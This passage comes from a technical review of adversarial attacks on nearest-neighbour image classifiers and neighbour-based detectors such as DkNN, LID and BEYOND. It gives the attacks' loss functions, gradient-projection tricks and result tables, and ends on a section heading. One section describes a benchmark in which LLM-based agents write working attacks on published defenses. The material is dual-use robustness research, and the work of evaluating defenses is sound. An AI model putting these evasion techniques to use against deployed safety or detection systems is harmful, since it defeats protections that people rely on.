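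The attack therefore needs a function that depends on which side of η each guide lies. A hard step would have no useful gradient, so Sitawarin and Wagner replaced it with a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−αu)), with α = 4. For a guide 0.5 beyond the threshold the sigmoid is 0.88, at the threshold it is 0.5, and for a guide 0.5 inside it is 0.12. The curve is steepest at the threshold, so the gradient concentrates on guides that are close to gaining or losing a vote. For the DkNN, the attack adds up the losses from all layers:

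minimise over δ: Σ_λ Σᵢ wᵢ · σ(‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(z + δ)‖ − η_λ)

Here f_λ gives the representation at layer λ. The attacker does not have to decide in advance which layers to win.

Sitawarin and Wagner used the 75 guides from a single wrong class that were closest to the digit at the first layer, and kept them fixed for all 400 steps. They also fixed each η at its average over the training set, because recalculating it would have required a new neighbour search at every step.

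They rebuilt the DkNN for MNIST and compared their attack with guide matching and with a crude attack that moves the digit in a straight line towards the average image of another class. The sizes and credibilities in the table are averages over successful attacks.

| Attack on the DkNN | Limit on the change | Accuracy | l2 size | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.83% | | 0.66 |
| Straight line to a class average | none | 13.13% | 4.41 | 0.02 |
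| Matching one guide | l-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Matching one guide | l2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Smooth vote | l-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Smooth vote | l2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |
| Smooth vote | penalty on l2 size | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |

At an l-infinity budget of 0.2, attacking with the smooth vote reduced accuracy to 17.44 per cent, while matching one guide left it at 88.91 per cent. At 0.3, accuracy fell to zero, whereas Papernot and McDaniel had succeeded on only 19.6 per cent of digits at that budget.

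Sitawarin and Wagner show an example of a 6 that the DkNN classifies as a 5. Its neighbours are still mostly 6s at the first layer, but almost all are 5s at the last. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) also found that adversarial images usually keep many neighbours of the correct class in the first layers. Images altered under l1 and l2 limits often kept a majority of correct-class neighbours even near the last hidden layer. Under l-infinity limits, almost all the neighbours in a CIFAR-10 network came from the wrong class after several layers. Papernot and McDaniel had hoped that conflict between layers would expose an attack. The conflict does appear, but the DkNN still assigns the wrong label if wrong-class neighbours in the later layers outvote the correct ones.

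The defender could still use low credibility to detect attacks, since most attacked digits scored below 0.1. But rejecting every digit below that threshold would reduce accuracy on clean digits to 91.15 per cent and still let through 28 per cent of attacked digits at a budget of 0.2 and 43 per cent at 0.3. All the attacked digits accepted at 0.3 would have wrong labels, because every attack succeeds at that budget. The attack was not designed to raise credibility, and Sitawarin and Wagner expected that simple adjustments, such as more guides or more steps, could raise it further.

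### Fresh guides and several starting points

The fixed guides and thresholds become less suitable as the image moves, because different stored examples come within reach. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, corrected this and replaced the sigmoid with a hinge, a function that is zero on one side of a threshold and rises steadily on the other:

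minimise over δ: Σ_λ Σᵢ max{ wᵢ · (d_λ(xᵢ, x + δ)² − η_λ²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²

Here d_λ is the distance at layer λ, and Δ is a tiny margin that prevents ties. If η is 2, a wrong-class guide at distance 2.5 adds 2.25 to the loss, and one at 1.9 adds nothing because it is already close enough to count as a neighbour. A true-class guide at 1.9 adds 0.39, but adds nothing once it is safely beyond 2. Sitawarin and Wagner chose the hinge to avoid numerical problems with the exponentials in the sigmoid. The hinge's slope also does not shrink for distant wrong-class guides, whereas the sigmoid's slope at 2 units beyond the threshold is only about a thousandth of its slope at the threshold.

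The attack has three other important changes.

1. Half of the guides now come from the true class, so the attack also pushes away examples that would vote for the right answer.
2. The attack searches for new guides and recalculates η at regular intervals, for example every 20 steps.
3. It runs several times, once from the original image and then from nearby training images of other classes. A run that starts from a wrong-class image has already fooled the classifier, and the term c‖δ‖² draws it back towards the original.

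The attack saves the smallest successful change it finds. Sitawarin and Wagner tested how close this change is to the true minimum on kNN classifiers that compare pixels, using 2,000 stored images of 3s and 5s. The table gives the average l2 size of the change and the running time for 100 images.

| k | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Region-by-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.43 (1 minute) | 2.75 (5 minutes) | 2.48 (30 hours, exact) |
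| 3 | 3.91 (1 minute) | 2.97 (5 minutes) | 2.99 (11 hours, approximate) |
| 5 | 3.98 (1 minute) | 3.09 (5 minutes) | 3.25 (44 hours, approximate) |

For k = 1, the new attack's changes were 11 per cent larger than the smallest possible ones, and the 2019 attack's were 39 per cent larger. The exact minimum is not available for larger k or for searches in feature space, so the figures for deep classifiers could be too high by an unknown amount.

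### How much change each classifier needs

Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked several defenses on the full MNIST dataset. All the defenses used the small network from the original DkNN tests, trained either normally or adversarially. The table gives the average l2 size of the change needed to fool each classifier. The figures for the two networks without a neighbour search come from the CW attack.

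| Classifier | Accuracy on clean digits | 2019 attack | 2020 attack or CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.78% | | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | | 2.83 |
| kNN on pixels, k = 5 | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN, plain network | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained network | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| kNN on one late layer, plain network | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
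| kNN on one late layer, adversarially trained network | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey-style search, plain network | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey-style search, adversarially trained network | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Fooling the DkNN took a change about a quarter larger than fooling the plain network. The DkNN had 94.4 per cent accuracy under CW, but CW had stopped just after fooling the network. A slightly larger change, aimed at the neighbours, would have fooled the DkNN as well.

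Conclusions about a classifier's robustness can depend heavily on the attack used to test it. The Dubey-style classifier appeared harder to fool than the plain network under the 2019 attack (2.01 compared with 1.40), but was easier to fool under the 2020 attack (1.26).

No defense was as robust as the adversarially trained network alone. Adding a neighbour search to that network improved accuracy on clean digits but reduced the change an attacker needed from 2.83 to between 2.30 and 2.46. Part of this drop may come from the use of different attacks, since the network alone was tested with CW, and a stronger attack might have found smaller changes for it too.

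Searching on pixels was safer than searching on an ordinary network's features, at 2.19 compared with 1.75 or less. The 2019 experiments found the same for l-infinity changes of 0.2, with a kNN classifier on pixels keeping 85.14 per cent accuracy and the DkNN keeping 17.44 per cent. An attacker can move an ordinary network's representation a long way with a small change to the pixels, which doesn't help against a search on the pixels themselves. On harder datasets, though, a defender has to use features.

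These averages come from only 100 digits per classifier, all classified correctly before the attack. Sitawarin and Wagner tested only l2 changes because gradient methods generally do not work well for finding the smallest l-infinity change.

Sitawarin and Wagner's Dubey-style classifier also differed greatly from the original, because it searched MNIST training digits, each represented by 64 numbers, instead of up to 50 billion photographs. The attacks used to test the ImageNet version neither refreshed the neighbours nor used a threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner say that their attack has clear advantages over those, but that they cannot conclude the ImageNet version would fail. Nobody appears to have run their attack on a web-scale database.

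### The cost of high credibility

One result favours the DkNN. The 2020 attack normally stops at the smallest change that flips the label, which leaves credibility very low. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore modified the attack to keep an altered digit only if a large share of its neighbours belonged to the wrong class. The average change had to grow from 1.75 to 3.39 for about 98 per cent of the neighbours to come from that class, and to 4.03 for all of them to, which gives a credibility of 1. Changes of this size were clearly visible and contained recognisable features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility could be a good filter for l2 attacks on MNIST.

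Both figures exceed the 2.83 needed to fool the adversarially trained network, but a defender would have to reject many clean digits to benefit. When 98 per cent of the 300 neighbours agree, the credibility is 0.275, so a threshold at this level could reject about a quarter of clean digits. Requiring a credibility of 1 would reject far more. The 2020 paper does not report how much change an attack would need to pass a threshold of 0.1, which is closer to what a defender could tolerate.

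The attack could also be improved, because the new rule selected results with high credibility but the guides and the loss were still the ones designed for small changes. Sitawarin and Wagner acknowledge that better guides or a better attack might overturn their conclusion. An earlier attack by Li and colleagues, described below, had already reached a mean credibility of 0.46 with a mean l2 size of 3.0. Many individual digits scored below that average, but the result suggests that high credibility does not always require a change as large as 4.03.

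### A network trained to imitate the vote

AdvKNN, an attack Li and colleagues published in 2019, trains a small network to predict the neighbours' vote rather than smoothing the vote with a formula. The network takes the representation at one layer and outputs the share of neighbours it expects from each class. Because the network is differentiable, an attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the pixels and use that gradient in FGSM or BIM.

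The simplest way to train the block would be to teach it only the winning label. But a vote of 75 to 0 and one of 38 to 37 have the same winner, although the second is much easier to overturn. Li and colleagues therefore train the block mainly on the full shares, using the loss

Σ p · log(p/q)

where p is the true share of each class among the neighbours and q is the block's prediction. If the true shares are 80 and 20 per cent and the block predicts 60 and 40, the loss is 0.09. It is zero when the prediction is exact. They add the ordinary classification loss with a weight of 0.3.

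In the tests, the block was a single layer attached to the network's third layer. The table compares the DkNN's accuracy under ordinary attacks and under the same attacks run through the block, with settings from the original DkNN paper.

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.90% | 28.60% | 31.65% |
| FGSM through the block | 28.08% | 19.94% | 24.65% |
| BIM | 16.80% | 17.90% | 16.28% |
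| BIM through the block | 5.97% | 10.23% | 12.88% |

The block made both attacks on the DkNN stronger on all three datasets, even though it imitated the search at only one of the layers the DkNN uses. The improvement was smaller for BIM on Fashion-MNIST. On that dataset, ordinary BIM did slightly better against a kNN classifier that searched only the third layer, leaving it with 5.82 per cent accuracy, compared with 7.54 per cent for BIM with the block.

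Li and colleagues also found that a credibility threshold of 0.5 would catch only 71.42 per cent of their attacks while rejecting nearly half of clean digits. However, the attack depends on knowing the defender's network. When they tested the same altered digits on a DkNN built on another network, LeNet5, accuracy was 70.04 per cent under BIM through the block, compared with 72.61 per cent under ordinary BIM.

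### The ASK loss and larger images

Researchers had previously tested attacks aimed at the DkNN's neighbours only on simple images such as digits and clothing. In *ASK* ("adversarial soft k-nearest neighbour"), Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested them on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that they used at 128 by 128 pixels.

Their attack finds the K stored examples of each class that are closest to the original image. For class c, it takes the average similarity a_c between those examples and the altered image, and calculates

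S_c = exp(a_c / τ)

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss at one layer is

L = −log( S_y / Σ_c S_c )

where y is the true class. This is the usual loss for training a classifier, with similarities to stored examples in place of the network's class scores. Suppose the average cosine similarities are 0.90 for cats, 0.84 for dogs and 0.60 for birds, and τ is 0.03. The true class, cat, has 88 per cent of the total and the loss is 0.13. If the attacker lowers the cat similarity to 0.85 and raises the dog similarity to 0.88, the cat's share falls to 27 per cent and the loss rises to 1.31.

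The attack increases a weighted sum of these losses over the chosen layers in small steps, as PGD does. Every class appears in the sum, so the attacker does not need to choose a target. The similarities change smoothly, so the attacker does not need a threshold η either.

Wang and colleagues link the loss to mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. They show that, with C classes, the mutual information between the altered image and the stored examples of its true class is at least log(C − 1) − L. They use this to explain why the attack should still work when the attacker does not know k or the layers searched. However, raising L lowers only this minimum, and the mutual information itself could remain high, so this claim needs experimental evidence.

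Wang and colleagues attacked DkNN classifiers built on adversarially trained networks, VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 for Imagenette. They would have learned little from a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, because Wang and colleagues had reported in 2021 that a DkNN built on such a network has poor robustness even against attacks not designed for the DkNN. The table gives accuracy at an l-infinity perturbation budget of 8/255, with five neighbours per layer and cosine similarity.

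| Dataset | Blocks of layers searched | ASK | AdvKNN | 2019 Sitawarin–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Third | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fourth | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Third and fourth | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |
| Imagenette | Third | 34.4% | 58.8% | 51.4% |
| Imagenette | Fourth | 26.7% | 44.9% | 56.5% |
| Imagenette | Third and fourth | 34.5% | 50.5% | 58.4% |

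In every row, ASK lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points more than either older attack, so a defender who had tested only with the older attacks would have overestimated the DkNN's accuracy by at least that much. Wang and colleagues report that ASK also ran about 20 times faster.

The comparison probably favours ASK, since every attack ran for 20 steps and Sitawarin and Wagner had originally used 400. Running ASK for 100 steps on the fourth block of the CIFAR-10 network lowered accuracy only from 36.7 to 36.0 per cent, but the older attacks might have gained more from extra steps. Wang and colleagues also left out the 2020 attack, which uses fresh guides and several starts, so it remains unclear whether that attack or ASK is stronger.

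Hiding the DkNN's settings gave the defender little protection. When the DkNN searched the fourth block, its accuracy was 55.2 per cent under an attack on the third block and 36.7 per cent under an attack on the fourth. But an attacker who didn't know which block the defender used could target both, which reduced accuracy to 37.1 per cent. Not knowing the number of neighbours weakened the attack somewhat more. A DkNN with 75 neighbours per layer had an accuracy of 46.8 per cent when the attack assumed 15 neighbours and 40.8 per cent when it assumed 75.

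The images that the attack failed on tended to lie deep within their own class. Before the attack, all 50 nearest neighbours shared one label for 87 per cent of these images, but for only 23 per cent of the images on which the attack succeeded. This suggests that features which group each class more tightly might be harder to attack. Wang and colleagues also use their loss to train such features.

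Under ASK, the DkNN with both blocks had 41.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 34.5 per cent on Imagenette. The networks' own outputs did worse under PGD at the same budget, with 31.65 and 19.6 per cent. The attacks differ, so some of the gap could disappear under a stronger attack on the neighbours, as it did for the Dubey-style classifier on MNIST.

The choice of layers probably explains some of it too. Wang and colleagues searched the third and fourth of five blocks because these were the most robust, and they note that the fifth is about as vulnerable as the output. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) searched only the second-to-last layer of robustly trained networks, with 50 neighbours, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The neighbour vote performed about as well under attack as the network's own classifier, and the paper attributes the robustness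 to the features rather than the classifier.

ASK appears to be the most recent attack designed specifically for nearest-neighbour classifiers in hidden layers. Its tests measured only whether the label changed, so they do not show how much credibility the DkNN would give to attacked photographs.

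## Attacks designed to pass neighbour-based detectors

An attacker can change the label a nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image by pulling the image's representation towards stored examples of another class. To get past a detector as well, the attacker must cause a wrong label and keep the detector score ordinary enough for the defender to accept the image, within a single perturbation budget.

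### Why adding the two losses can fail

The obvious method is to combine both goals in one quantity and minimise it:

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

Here L is low when the classifier returns the wrong label the attacker wants, g is the detector's score, shifted so that values above zero raise an alarm, and λ sets the weight of that score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this approach often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

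Suppose λ is 1 and the search has found two altered images. The first has L = 2 and g = −3, so it passes the detector easily but is still classified correctly. The second has L = 0.2 and g = −0.1, so it is misclassified and narrowly passes the detector. Only the second is a successful attack, but the search ranks the first higher because its total, L + λg, is −1, while the second's is 0.1. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attacker has used part of the budget to lower a detector score that was already low enough. With λ = 0.5, the totals would be 0.5 and 0.15, and the search would rank the second image higher. But the attacker doesn't know a good λ in advance, and a value that works at the start of the search may not work at the end.

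The gradients can also conflict. If the direction that lowers L nearly matches the one that raises g, each step towards the wrong label makes the image more suspicious to the detector, and the next step undoes the progress. The attack then fails even when a suitable image exists within the budget, and a researcher who tries no other attack may conclude that the detector is robust.

### Removing the conflicting part of each step

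Bryniarski and colleagues' first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one goal at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the image has the wrong label, then follows the detector's gradient, and switches back if the label reverts. Their second remedy, Orthogonal-PGD, also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal.

1. The attacker computes two gradients with respect to the pixels, one for the classifier's loss and one for the detector's score.
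2. If the image does not yet have the wanted label, the attacker works on the classifier, and otherwise on the detector. Call the gradient for the current goal a and the other one b.
3. The attacker subtracts from a the part that lies along b:

   a⊥ = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b

4. The attacker moves the image a small distance against a⊥ and clips any change that exceeds the budget.

Suppose the classifier's gradient is a = (3, 1) and the detector's is b = (−3, 1). For a very small step, moving against a would lower the classifier's loss at a rate of 10 and raise the detector's score at a rate of 8. The formula gives a⊥ = (0.6, 1.8). Moving against a⊥ lowers the loss at a rate of only 3.6 but leaves the detector's score unchanged. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, the subtraction would leave nothing, but with thousands of pixel values it will usually leave a usable direction.

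Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four previously unbroken detectors, using Orthogonal-PGD on all four and the selective version on three. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, Orthogonal-PGD succeeded every time against all four, even though the attacker had to produce a specific, randomly chosen wrong label. Neither version is always better. Against a detector that uses hidden activations, with a budget of 0.01, the selective version succeeded 83 per cent of the time and the orthogonal version 37 per cent. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying the attack without studying the detector. None of the four detectors uses a neighbour search, which adds a further difficulty because the neighbours change as the attack alters the image.

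### Density estimates on hidden features

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already bypassed ten detectors. One of them, by Feinman and colleagues, measures how densely training images surround the input in the last hidden layer. With φ as the network up to that layer, it averages

exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

over the training images s of the predicted class, and raises an alarm if the average is low. With σ = 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02, so the nearest examples dominate. Carlini and Wagner describe the method as effectively a k-nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's features.

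On CIFAR-10, no special attack was necessary. Images from the ordinary CW attack had a higher density than their originals 80 per cent of the time, so the detector would have found the attacked image less suspicious than the clean one. On MNIST the detector did catch the ordinary attack, and Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density:

max(−log(density) − m, 0)

They set m to the median of −log(density) over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered digit has a higher density than half of those images, which avoids some unnecessary perturbation. They also split the search into two phases, first finding an altered digit that the network misclassified and then adjusting it until the detector accepted it. The attack still succeeded on MNIST, but the average l2 change rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 3.81, at which point people can begin to notice it.

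The attack estimated the density from a random sample of only 100 training images. It worked equally well when the training data was split so that the attacker had 5 per cent and the defender had the other 95 per cent. But Dubey and colleagues' attack on a web-scale database worked poorly without the defender's own photographs. The density attack moves the input towards a region where images of a whole class are common, and almost any sample of the class is enough to locate that region.

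The success of a joint attack can depend heavily on the choice of loss, as Carlini and Wagner found with another of Feinman and colleagues' detectors. This detector switches off random units in the network and measures how much the output varies. Their first joint attack failed, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the images. For the second, they fixed several random choices of units and searched for an image that all the resulting networks would mislabel in the same way. This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

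### How LID failed

Ma and colleagues tested a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how the distances to an input's neighbours are spaced. Their defense-aware attack added a penalty for high LID to the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, and it never succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, saw this as a sign of a faulty attack. The CW attack does not limit the size of the change, so it could in principle turn the image into an ordinary picture of another class. A success rate of zero therefore means that the search got stuck.

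They attributed the problem to the way an input's neighbours change during the attack. The gradient of the LID penalty gives a direction relative to the input's current neighbours, but an image that passes the detector will generally have different ones, so following the gradient doesn't lead to such an image. The early attacks on the DkNN had a similar weakness because they kept the same guide samples throughout the search.

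Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector instead of repairing the penalty, and made high-confidence adversarial examples, which the network assigns to the wrong class by a wide margin. At an l-infinity budget of 0.015, these reduced the network's accuracy to 2 per cent. LID accepted 97 per cent of them, compared with 98 per cent of unmodified images, probably because images far inside the wrong class have neighbours mainly from that class, spaced much as they are for its real members. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they had intended LID only as a way of studying adversarial examples, not as a defense.

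Lu and colleagues found that training the detector on high-confidence examples did not fix it. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on CW images that had only just crossed the decision boundary caught 89 per cent of such images. When they raised the confidence setting κ from 0 to 20 for both training and testing, the detection rate fell to 43 per cent. Training on five confidence levels together gave detection rates below 46 per cent at every level, including the lowest.

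The tests with images built against a different network are convincing only for MNIST. With κ at 40, about two-thirds of the MNIST images from the EAD attack both fooled the network and passed the detector. Detection rates were even lower on CIFAR-10, but the network labelled at least 69 per cent of the transferred images correctly, so most of them were not successful attacks.

### BEYOND against informed attackers

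BEYOND uses a second network to compare the input with 50 altered copies of it. He et al. argue that passing one of its two checks makes the other harder to pass. An attacker needs a large change to give the copies the wrong label, since rotation and colour shifts weaken the attack, but a large change also separates the input's representation from those of its copies.

The BEYOND paper tested its detector against a joint attack that averages its losses over all the copies. On CIFAR-100, the detector's AUC was still 0.885 at the setting that most favoured the attacker. The paper also ran Orthogonal-PGD on CIFAR-10, measuring the accuracy of the classifier and detector together.

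| System | Budget | Accuracy at 5% false alarms | Accuracy at 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND with an ordinary classifier | 0.01 | 88.38% | 98.81% |
| BEYOND with an ordinary classifier | 8/255 | 13.80% | 48.20% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | 0.01 | 96.30% | 99.30% |
| BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | 8/255 | 94.50% | 97.80% |

With an ordinary classifier, BEYOND offers considerable protection at the smaller budget but little at the usual one. At the usual budget it scores 13.80 per cent, far below the 75.28 per cent that the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench achieves without rejecting any images.

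The 94.50 per cent in the last row is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' other results. They combined BEYOND with each of four adversarially trained classifiers and attacked them with AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and the best combination had 84.40 per cent accuracy. An attacker who knows about the detector can still submit those AutoAttack images, so if both tests used the same settings and counted success the same way, accuracy against that attacker cannot exceed 84.40 per cent. The higher figure suggests that Orthogonal-PGD was a weak attack on this system, or that the two tests counted success differently.

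The measurements of gradient conflict are also weaker evidence than they look. With a step size of 0.01, the gradients for the two checks conflicted in 56 per cent of cases at the smallest budget and 49 per cent at the largest. For comparison, two unrelated gradients would disagree in sign at about half the pixels. Such conflict can make an attack that adds the two losses fail, but it does not rule out the existence of a successful image.

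Nobody outside the group that developed BEYOND appears to have published a new attack on it. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which presents a detector based on inconsistencies between layers, cites a reported accuracy of 19.45 per cent for BEYOND at a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent. Its comparison under Orthogonal-PGD repeats He and colleagues' figure of 88.38 per cent, so it isn't a re-test. Under a joint attack, the paper's own detector had an accuracy of 44 to 54 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent, and 21 to 23 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

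### Detectors that no outsider has attacked

Outside groups also appear not to have run defense-aware tests on the influence-function detector of Cohen and colleagues or on LNG, the neighbour-graph detector of Abusnaina and colleagues. He and colleagues state that an informed attacker can bypass LNG, but their comparison used only attacks that were not designed to evade it. The newer methods based on class centres and on graphs of a network's layers also lack defense-aware tests by outside groups. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did attack their classifier and detector together, but they designed both the attack and the defense.

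The lack of a published break is weak evidence that these detectors are robust. A direct attack on the influence-function detector would have to differentiate through a computationally intensive calculation for thousands of training images, and few researchers may have thought it worth the effort. LNG looks easier to attack. Its graph network is differentiable once the neighbours are fixed, so an attacker could hold them fixed for a few steps, search for the neighbours again, and repeat, as Sitawarin and Wagner did against the DkNN in 2020.

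### Robust detection implies robust classification at half the distance

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to judge a detector without attacking it. He calls a detector robust on an image up to distance ε if the system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust up to ε/2.

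Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns its label. If not, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

The proof that this works takes three steps. Suppose the attacker has moved the original image x by at most ε/2.

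1. The original lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. The search therefore always has something to find.
2. Any image x′ that the search returns is within ε/2 of x̂, and x̂ is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x.
3. The detector labels every image that it accepts within ε of x correctly, so x′ has the right label.

Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a decoder can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

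Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This rule also rejects clean images close to a decision boundary, so the detector's accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

The constructed classifier is impractical because searching every image within ε/2 is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr argues that it is still relevant to classifiers people can run, because the construction needs no extra training data and researchers know of no way to gain this much robustness from computing power alone. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images, which suggests that accuracy on new images is limited by a shortage of data rather than of computation.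 He presents this as evidence rather than proof. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier could still be a breakthrough, but its designers should say so and expect close scrutiny.

### Which detection claims look implausible

To apply the theorem, Tramèr converts published error rates into a lower limit on the robust accuracy that a paper implies:

100% − false-alarm rate − share of attacks missed − error rate on clean images

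He then compares this with the best classifier at half the budget. Twelve of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier much better than the best available. These three rows are from his comparison.

| Detector | Dataset | l2 budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
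| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

The implausible figure for LID comes from assuming that a detector that succeeds against a fixed list of attacks will succeed against every attack within the budget. Raghuram and colleagues used defense-aware attacks, and their results show that such tests can also be too weak. Their MNIST test allowed an l2 change of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace the digit with a different one, and no detector can recognise that as an attack.

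Results for certified defenses, which come from proofs, closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255. Being able to reject images therefore roughly doubles the change a system can withstand, but the problem remains hard.

The comparison can give reason to doubt a claim but cannot confirm one. For BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier, the formula gives an implied accuracy of about 80 to 82 per cent. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79 per cent at half the budget, so this test gives no strong reason to doubt BEYOND's figure, even though that figure conflicts with He and colleagues' own AutoAttack result.

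### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

According to *Learning to Verify* (2026), a credible test of a detector now requires researchers to attack it directly, check that the changes stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds, so that nobody credits the detector when the attack was merely weak. Some defenders also train detectors on such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) adapts adversarial training to detectors by repeatedly attacking the detector and adjusting its parameters to resist the attacks.

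Mistakes in setting the threshold can make a detector look robust. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested several detectors based on feature distances, on CIFAR-10 images with an l2 change of about 12, much larger than in standard attacks. One detector flagged every image from an attack designed to evade it. But the researchers had set its threshold on the same images used to fit it, and it also flagged 77 per cent of new clean images. Another detector, based on cosine distance to the nearest neighbours, flagged none of the altered images, even when the attack was not designed to evade it, because their features still pointed in much the same direction as those of training images.

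Writing an attack for every new detector takes expert time, which partly explains why so many have had no outside test. AI agents may change that. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defenses and asked them to write working attacks. Of the defenses, 51 were implementations from published research and 24 were simplified versions from a teaching course. An attack succeeded if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

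The agents worked through the stages a human expert would follow, which were getting the defense running, making it differentiable, trying a single FGSM step, and extending that to PGD. The best agent on the published code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions, at a cost of about 50 cents per defense. Making a defense differentiable is often the hardest stage and is also the main obstacle in attacking a neighbour search.

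The papers behind the benchmark include LID, Sitawarin and Wagner's 75-neighbour defense, and BAARD, a 2023 detector that compares an input with nearby training examples. They do not include BEYOND, LNG or the influence-function detector. Five of the six agents reduced BAARD's accuracy from 94.1 per cent to zero, and the sixth reduced it to 1.3 per cent. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have used simplified versions or poor settings for some defenses, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the published defense is broken.

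The agents' failures are not conclusive either. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The agents also used models from early 2025 or before. Current models are much better at programming, so the success rate of 11 in 51 probably understates what an attacker could now automate.

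## Training features so that neighbours resist attack

Most of the schemes described so far add a neighbour search or a detector to an already trained network. The attacks on them succeed largely because a small change to an image's pixels can move its representation a long way. A defender can also change the training to give the neighbour search better features. Some researchers have tried to control how the classes lie relative to one another in feature space. Others have had more success by training on attacked images so that attacks move the representations less. Neatly grouped classes make a neighbour search more accurate on clean images, but they can also make it easier to attack.

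### The soft nearest-neighbour loss

A neighbour vote gives no useful gradient to train on. The soft nearest-neighbour loss replaces it with a probability that changes smoothly. Suppose that for each image in a batch, one draws another image at random, with nearer images more likely to come up. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the two labels match, averaged over the batch. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used this loss in 2007, and Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, added a temperature T:

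−(1/b) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / T) ]

Here b is the number of images in the batch and xᵢ is the representation of image i. The upper sum covers the other images with the same label as i, and the lower sum covers every image in the batch except i.

If an anchor image has one same-class image at distance 1 and one image of another class at distance 2, their weights at T = 1 are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The probability of drawing the same-class image is then 0.953, and the loss is 0.049. At T = 10 the weights are 0.905 and 0.670, the probability is 0.574 and the loss is 0.554. The loss depends almost entirely on the closest images at low temperature, and distant images contribute more as the temperature rises.

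If the two images swapped places, the loss would be 3.049 at T = 1 and 0.854 at T = 10, so a low temperature also penalises a wrong-class neighbour much more heavily. To avoid choosing a temperature, Frosst and colleagues adjust T by gradient descent to minimise the loss for the batch. They use this minimum as their measure of entanglement, which is how mixed the classes are. When entanglement is low, a nearest-neighbour classifier is accurate. Several separate clusters per class work as well as one, provided each cluster contains only one class.

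### Mixing the classes on purpose
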